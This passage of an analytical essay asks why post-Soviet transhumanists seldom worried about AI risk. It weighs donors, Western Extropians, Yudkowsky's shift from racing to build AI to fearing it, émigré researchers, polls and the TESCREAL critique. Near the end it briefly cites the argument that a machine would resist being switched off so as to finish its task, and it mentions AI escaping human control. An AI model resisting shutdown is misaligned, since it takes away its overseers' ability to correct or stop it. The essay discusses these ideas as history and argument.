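He concentrates on ageing because it is "the number one killer in the world". He considers work on malaria, hunger and road accidents part of the same fight against death, but leaves it to others. By that standard AI risk comes last, because no AI has yet escaped human control and killed anyone. This is probably the best version of the patron explanation. However much he cares about human life, a donor who ranks problems by how many people they kill now will never get to one that could one day kill everyone.

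Yet Batin's foundation employed Alexey Turchin, Russia's main writer on AI risk. He has worked there since 2010, according to a profile by the Arch Mission Foundation. He had already published a book on human extinction by then, so Batin presumably knew of his interest in the subject when hiring him.

Turchin also published on AI risk under the name of the foundation, a Moscow life-extension charity. Besides the classification of AI catastrophes, he co-wrote a paper that sorted threats to humanity into six colours by how much prevention they call for (Turchin and Denkenberger 2018). It rated AI red, which made it more urgent than full-scale nuclear war, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, all rated orange. Natural pandemics and global warming were yellow, and asteroids were green.

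An affiliation doesn't show who paid for the work. The foundation may have paid Turchin to work on life extension while he wrote about AI in his own time. He also founded a digital-immortality start-up. The only money from the Russian movement that is at all likely to have supported work on AI risk is part of his salary, and nobody has published the amount. Samin's donations to MIRI came from the LessWrong circle rather than the older movement.

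Turchin's job weakens the idea that immortality patrons kept AI risk out of the movement, but it doesn't refute the idea that donors set the agenda. He had chosen the subject before he was hired, and no other staff seem to have joined him in it, which suggests that his patron tolerated one employee's interest rather than paying for a research programme.

### The state as a late patron

The Russian state has since become interested in longevity too. The state-run Russian Science Foundation supported seven projects on ageing in 2016–2020 and 43 in 2021–2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Boosts Funding for Aging and Longevity Research as Putin Ponders Immortality* (2025). The count comes from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025), which conservatively estimates that the funding rose from €215,000 to €1.8 million. One of the larger grants, worth up to €308,000, went to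 a project led by Maria Vorontsova, reportedly President Putin's eldest daughter. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Putin telling Xi Jinping that people might "even achieve immortality".

These sums are small for a foundation that awarded about €410 million in 2024, and they come too late to explain what transhumanists thought in 2003 or 2013. They pay for conventional biology, such as studies of immunity and neuronal activity. The state eventually chose the part of the transhumanist programme that looks most like ordinary medicine, rather than Itskov's artificial bodies.

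### Donors who paid for both

Abroad, rich people who wanted to live much longer have also paid for work on AI risk. *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2006) reported that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, pledged $3.5 million in September 2006 to the Methuselah Foundation, which the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey had set up to support research on postponing ageing. Thiel was also an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute. His pledge to Methuselah was about as large as Itskov's spending on the New York congress, but of the two men, only Thiel is known to have paid for AI risk work as well.

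Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $2.4 million in ether to the SENS Research Foundation, where de Grey was chief science officer, according to Quartz. Later that year he told Anna Dobryukha of the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the fight against ageing was the best thing to donate money to. He has also given to AI risk organisations. So a donor who ranks ageing first may also fund another cause if he is rich enough and someone asks him.

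Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was born in Soviet Estonia, became one of the leading donors to AI risk work. He is a weaker test of the patron explanation because he isn't mainly known for wanting immortality. His case shows that someone with a Soviet childhood could fund AI risk work, but one Estonian who made his fortune in an international company is limited evidence about Moscow.

Thiel and Buterin are biased examples because they were chosen for having funded both longevity and AI risk work. Nobody has counted the longevity donors who never gave anything to AI risk, and they may be the great majority. The two examples show that patrons who want immortality don't necessarily ignore AI risk, but not how often such patrons take an interest in it.

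AI risk work abroad did not depend on people who hoped to live for ever either. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence (2019)* includes in its history of the debate Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. That is more than three times what Itskov reportedly spent in New York. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blames public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". He names as its backers Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

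Sacks accuses donors of manufacturing concern about AI risk in America, while according to the patron explanation, donors in Russia left it out. Anyone who finds one of these claims convincing should take the other seriously. But Yudkowsky was writing about the danger before most of this money arrived, and Turchin had published on it before Batin employed him. In both countries, donors seem to have had more influence over how many people worked on AI risk than over who first came to believe in it.

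### Too few patrons

The small number of Russian patrons probably mattered more than what they wanted. Itskov was the movement's only conspicuously rich donor, and he arrived in 2011, when the RTD was eight years old. Batin was better at finding causes than at funding them, and KrioRus relied on fees. Even if one in four rich transhumanist donors eventually pays for work on AI risk, which is a generous guess, there is a 56 per cent chance that neither of two donors will.

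Patrons' motives also don't easily explain the lack of concern about AI risk before Itskov. The RTD and the founders of KrioRus had no rich patron to please, yet Pride and Medvedev wrote about strong AI in 2008 without treating it as a threat.

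## Comparison with Western transhumanists, émigrés and public opinion

Western transhumanists held most of the beliefs that might explain why Russian transhumanists worried little about AI. They wanted to live for ever, many of them hoped to upload their minds, and they trusted technology. Yet some of them came to fear AI. Comparing the two movements can show which beliefs are compatible with that fear, but it can't isolate a single cause, because the movements also differed in size, money and language.

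### The hopeful Extropians

The first organised transhumanists in the West called themselves Extropians. The Observer (1995) found some of them in an apartment in Culver City, California, and described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who had no time for "doomy stuff about finite resources". Their leader was Max More, a 30-year-old from Bristol. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as people who want to increase it. People with that aim have a reason to welcome a more intelligent machine.

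The Extropians had also heard a warning about superhuman intelligence. In *The Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He asked whether people could avoid this or at least guide events. In September 1998 he joined a long debate about his ideas on the Extropians' mailing list. The selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) opens with the question of whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

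The Extropians could read about the end of the human era in their own language and argue about it with the man who had predicted it, yet their official principles stayed optimistic. This is further evidence against the idea that a language barrier explains the lack of concern among Russians. If native English speakers could read the warning and remain hopeful for years, Russians might well have done the same with a perfect translation.

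### Yudkowsky's plan to build AI by 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did more than almost anyone to spread concern about AI risk, was among the most impatient of the Extropians. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message he sent to their mailing list at 17, he announced a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Three years later, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out a strategy for building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time to make the next redesign. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write the core of the software openly, as they had with Linux. Companies would build an industry around it, beginning with tools that help programmers find bugs. A nonprofit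 institute would pay for the last stage, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for the institute.

He expected opposition. His wishes included politicians who didn't interfere and "no fad television programs about the Singularity". If governments regulated AI research, he was prepared to evade the rules, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China.

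Yudkowsky was in this hurry partly because he was afraid of extinction. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and superhuman AI was the best hope of preventing that, so AI had to come before nanotechnology. He counted as failure any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system.

The RTD had reasoned similarly in its manifesto, but the Russians mostly hoped that improved human beings would save them, whereas Yudkowsky hoped that a machine able to think for itself would. Anyone who seriously plans to build such a machine must eventually decide what goals to give it. Itskov's engineers were planning bodies for people, so they could work for decades without facing that question.

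### How he changed his mind

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, at first called the Singularity Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In a January 2024 account of its work, MIRI said its original aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Tsiolkovsky had assumed the same about the inhabitants of other planets. This is a problem for the explanation that cosmism kept Russians from worrying about AI, because the founder of the best-known institute for AI risk started with the same belief.

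Yudkowsky lost the belief gradually. By 2001 he was recommending that builders choose a design they knew to be friendly, but only as a precaution, and he wasn't sure that a superintelligence could spend its powers on something as pointless as paperclips. After he published a draft paper on AI in 2002, a reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that the AI in it looked a lot like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too difficult for engineers, because they wouldn't understand what they were building.

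He describes what happened next in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He was trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forces the future into a particular outcome without any mind involved. Until then he had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, but this third example made him see that all three were optimisation processes. He then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and wiped out humanity for nothing.

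This history gives some support to the vessel explanation. Yudkowsky never thought of AI as a new body for a person, but he took the human mind as his model and wasn't properly afraid of AI until he gave up that model. This took him about six years, even though he thought about AI constantly and had readers who pointed out what he was missing. A person who pictured every machine mind as an uploaded human mind would have had to change their view even more. The members of Russia 2045 also seem to have had nobody like Gilliam to prompt them.

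Yudkowsky also describes an emotional obstacle in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He grew up loving technology and thought of the future as indestructible. Even when he accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he still believed that if humanity survived, the AI would arrive and be too intelligent to go wrong. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. In late 2002 he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and his "childhood technophilia finally broke". The Moscow transhumanists Bernstein met similarly took the future's stability for granted.

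He also admits that he delayed to protect his reputation. AI researchers respected people who were ready to write code, and a man who said he wasn't ready and didn't yet know how to get ready immediately lost their respect. Looking back, he thought researchers could easily imagine a rival beating them but found it very hard to imagine that their own mistake could kill six billion people.

Yudkowsky wrote these essays about six years after the events, for readers he wanted to teach to admit their mistakes. He says that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* places the final change in 2003 rather than late 2002. The message of 1996 and the plan of 1999 were written at the time, so there is no doubt about where he started, but his reasons for changing are much less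 certain than the change itself.

### Ideas or a handful of people

Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel shared most of Yudkowsky's ideas but didn't come to worry about AI risk as he did. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, describes the three men's close ties. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil were both active Extropians and founded the Singularity Summit conference with Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel to work at his institute.

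Kurzweil has written about the dangers of AI, but he still expected machine intelligence to spread through the universe and transform its "dumb" matter into something sublime. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), predicted in his *Cosmist Manifesto* of 2010 that "humans will merge with technology". Pride and Medvedev had written nearly the same thing two years earlier. The Russian leaders seem to be ordinary transhumanists when compared with Kurzweil and Goertzel, and it seems to be Yudkowsky's concern about AI risk that is exceptional and needs explaining.

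If changes of mind like Yudkowsky's were rare everywhere, chance could account for a good part of the gap. If each leading transhumanist had a one in ten chance (an invented figure) of changing his mind as Yudkowsky did, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65 per cent in a movement with ten leaders and about 34 per cent in a movement with four. Some bad luck could then explain the Russian case without Fedorov or Soviet schooling.

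Yudkowsky's role at the institute mattered as much as his opinion. He and the Atkinses had founded it to speed up AI, so when he changed his mind, the institute could change its work with him, and nobody had to persuade a donor to found a new one for AI risk. Alexey Turchin had reached similar conclusions in Moscow by about 2008, but he ran no organisation, and the people who did were busy with cryonics and ageing. If Medvedev had been the one to translate Yudkowsky's chapter and had believed it, the RTD's history might look quite different.

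Transhumanist ideas may themselves have led people to worry about AI risk. Vinge had given his warning in 1993, and Bostrom had finished the first version of his paper on existential risks by 2001, before Yudkowsky's final change of mind. They did not reach their views wholly independently, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other's circle from the Extropian list. Still, more than one person came to worry about AI risk through transhumanism, so the concern probably didn't depend on one man and a science fiction story.

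Later, the argument convinced people who had never been transhumanists, as the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* shows. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, gave the subject a respectability that cryonicists could not. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Future of Life Institute followed in May. Nobody of comparable standing in Russian science seems to have taken up the cause in those years.

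Comparing the two movements at the same date is unfair to the Russians, who started later. Western transhumanists had been organised since the late 1980s and took roughly fourteen years to produce an institute that worked on AI risk. Fourteen years from the founding of the RTD would be 2017, when the Russian movement was already past its peak. The Russians could read the conclusions that others had already reached, so allowing them the full fourteen years would be too generous. But in 2008 their movement was only in its sixth year, while California's was about twenty years old.

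### Researchers from the Soviet Union

Several people with Soviet origins have worked on AI safety abroad. Roman Yampolskiy, born in Soviet Latvia, earned his doctorate at the University at Buffalo and is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He argues that people may never be able to control a superintelligent machine. Victoria Krakovna studied in Toronto and at Harvard, helped found the Future of Life Institute, and does safety research at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, born in what is now Nizhny Novgorod, moved to Israel with his family when he was five and earned his doctorate in Toronto. He co-founded OpenAI and later the company Safe Superintelligence.

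All three did their advanced studies in North America, so they are a poor test of whether Soviet education explains the lack of concern about AI risk. Sutskever can't test this at all, because he left before he was old enough to start school. The three do show that people with Soviet family backgrounds can worry about AI, but few people would dispute that.

The three émigrés' careers do not establish that Russian institutions were the obstacle. They took up AI safety once they were somewhere with supervisors, jobs and colleagues, but a child who emigrates changes school, language, friends and reading at the same time. They are also on the list because they work on AI safety. To learn whether emigration made the difference, one would have to take all the Soviet-born AI researchers abroad and compare the share who went into safety with the share among their colleagues from other countries.

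Adults who emigrated would be more informative, because they took their education with them. The two relevant cases point in different directions. Alexander Bolonkin, the Soviet-trained engineer who warned of a "non-biological civilization" in 1999, was living in the United States by then. Batin moved to Los Angeles, in the same state as MIRI and many of its donors, but went on raising money for research on ageing. He had settled on that cause long before he moved, and for someone like that, being close to the institutions may make little difference.

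### What opinion polls could add

Most opinion polls on AI don't separate fear of catastrophe from other worries, so they are weak evidence of whether Russians in general are unusually relaxed about AI risk. In the World Risk Poll, which it conducts in more than a hundred countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup has asked whether machines that can think and make decisions will mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI and someone who expects AI to kill everyone would both answer "harm". The Pew Research Center's 2025 international survey, which did not include Russia among its 25 countries, also combined these fears by asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned.

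Even well-worded national polls would hardly ever reach transhumanists. A typical Russian survey interviews about 1,600 of the country's roughly 115 million adults. If the transhumanist movement had 100 active members, the expected number in the sample would be 0.0014. Counting everyone on Russia 2045's register as a Russian adult, which is an overestimate, would raise that number to about 0.7. Polls can describe the society around the movement, but this is useful only if the movement's attitudes came from that society.

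The war has made Russian polls harder to interpret. VCIOM, one of the largest pollsters, belongs to the state, and since March 2022 Russians have risked prosecution for "discrediting" the army. AI is a much safer subject than the war, but people who distrust the authorities may refuse to talk to any interviewer. If they also distrust government technology, the remaining sample will look more content with AI than the country is. A difference between Russian polls from before and after 2022 could therefore reflect a change in who answers rather than a change of opinion.

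A fairly cheap poll could still test the explanation from Soviet schooling. Pollsters would have to ask directly whether an AI could one day act against its builders' wishes, and compare the answers of Russians educated before 1991 with those of younger Russians. They would also need to ask the same question in a country with no Soviet past, because older and younger people may differ everywhere.

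### The TESCREAL bundle

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a well-known critique of AI companies, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru treat transhumanism, cosmism and worry about AI as parts of a single movement. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies explain why companies are trying to build AGI, and that much of the thinking behind that goal comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, talk of "safety" helps the companies avoid responsibility for harming marginalised groups. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which others can test.

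The thesis makes a historical claim, that the seven ideologies grew out of each other through the same few people. Yudkowsky's career fits this very well, since he was an Extropian and a singularitarian before he founded the rationalist community. The thesis also claims that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up share one vision, in which posthumans fill the universe. In a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls this vision the backdrop to the whole debate.

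Torres's best evidence for the shared vision is Yudkowsky's remark that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who care about each other and have fun. The remark resembles Tsiolkovsky's hope that higher beings would replace imperfect ones. On this reading, Yudkowsky objects to the machines he expects companies to build because nothing of value would survive in them.

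The Truthdig article is less convincing about when the worry began. Torres writes that some people started to fear AI as AGI came closer. But Yudkowsky changed his mind around 2002, when nobody was close to building AGI, because he rethought what a goal is.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about nearly everything concerning AI, but they agree that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both strike a medieval peasant as believers in liberal democracy. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all, since many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan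 also thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts, because a person who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change whatever their philosophy.

Torres replies that the seven ideologies look distinct from close up but nearly the same from a distance. Torres also rejects the charge, made by Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, that the thesis is a conspiracy theory, and calls it a description of where Silicon Valley's worldview came from. Some of the description is very loose. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and one reader answered with a guess of 5 to 10 per cent of adults there, but neither offered a survey.

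The definition has also changed. In 2023 Torres counted anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies as a "TESCREAList". Under the later essay's definition, a TESCREAList must believe that people ought to create a new posthuman species. This resolves the problem of Brennan's effective altruists, who no longer count, but the bundle also no longer includes everyone who is worried about AI.

Itskov would qualify under either definition, so Russia is an interesting case for the thesis. The table compares the seven parts with what existed in Russia.

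| Part of the bundle | Nearest Russian equivalent |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | The RTD, KrioRus and Russia 2045 |
| Extropianism | Many libertarian members, but no known organisation of that name |
| Singularitarianism | A "singularity crisis" around mid-century in which machines play no part |
| Cosmism | The original version, with a circle of Fedorov's followers in Moscow |
| Rationalism | A separate and mostly later circle around LessWrong |
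| Effective altruism | A Russian society by 2018 |
| Longtermism | Turchin's work on human extinction comes closest |

Russia therefore had plenty of transhumanism and cosmism but little of the thinking about AI that accompanied them in California. This suggests that the ideologies in the bundle are connected by particular people and places more than by logic. Someone can want to become posthuman, quote Tsiolkovsky and organise a world congress without taking much interest in AGI as either a hope or a threat. The Russian case doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, who set out to explain the race to build AGI in American companies and never claimed that any two of the ideologies would produce the rest.

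The most important thing missing from post-Soviet transhumanism was probably singularitarianism. Western transhumanists such as Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to bring about everything else they wanted, including immortality, so when they began to doubt that it would turn out well, they had to doubt their whole future. Itskov's plan depended on brain science and robotics and did not need an independent AI. People may have to place great hopes in a machine before they study it closely enough to be frightened.

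The word "cosmism" makes the bundle look more Russian than it is. In the Truthdig article it means Goertzel's philosophy. A speaker in Tribune's *The Curious Sci Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) distinguishes this modern form, transhumanism plus the ambition to re-engineer the entire universe, from the older one, in which bodily resurrection was central. Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* nevertheless names nineteenth-century Russian cosmism as one of the movement's roots. The back cover of Goertzel's *Cosmist Manifesto* credits Tsiolkovsky and others with introducing the term around 1900, although scholars first applied the label to them in the 1970s. Goertzel borrowed a Russian name, but it is less clear how much he took from Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky. Fedorov's duty to the dead, for example, is hard to find in Goertzel's plan to let people leave biology behind.

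In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) points out that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries who work at well-funded universities and foundations. He means this as a criticism of their outlook, but it also fits the view that Russia lacked the jobs and money for such work. He is less reliable on Bostrom's argument. He attributes to Bostrom the premise that intelligent beings will seek to dominate because natural selection made animals that way, whereas Bostrom argues that a machine would resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task.

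*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the threat of apocalypse has spurred these people to try to build AGI first. This accurately describes Yudkowsky in 1999, when he wanted to build AGI before nanotechnology arrived, but not what he did after 2002, when he decided he had to stop.

According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some AI ethics researchers think the influence of these ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on aligning AI with human aims. An idea's history can be a good reason to check who benefits from it, but it can't settle whether a machine would resist being switched off. The Russian transhumanists shared much of that history, and most of them never considered that question.
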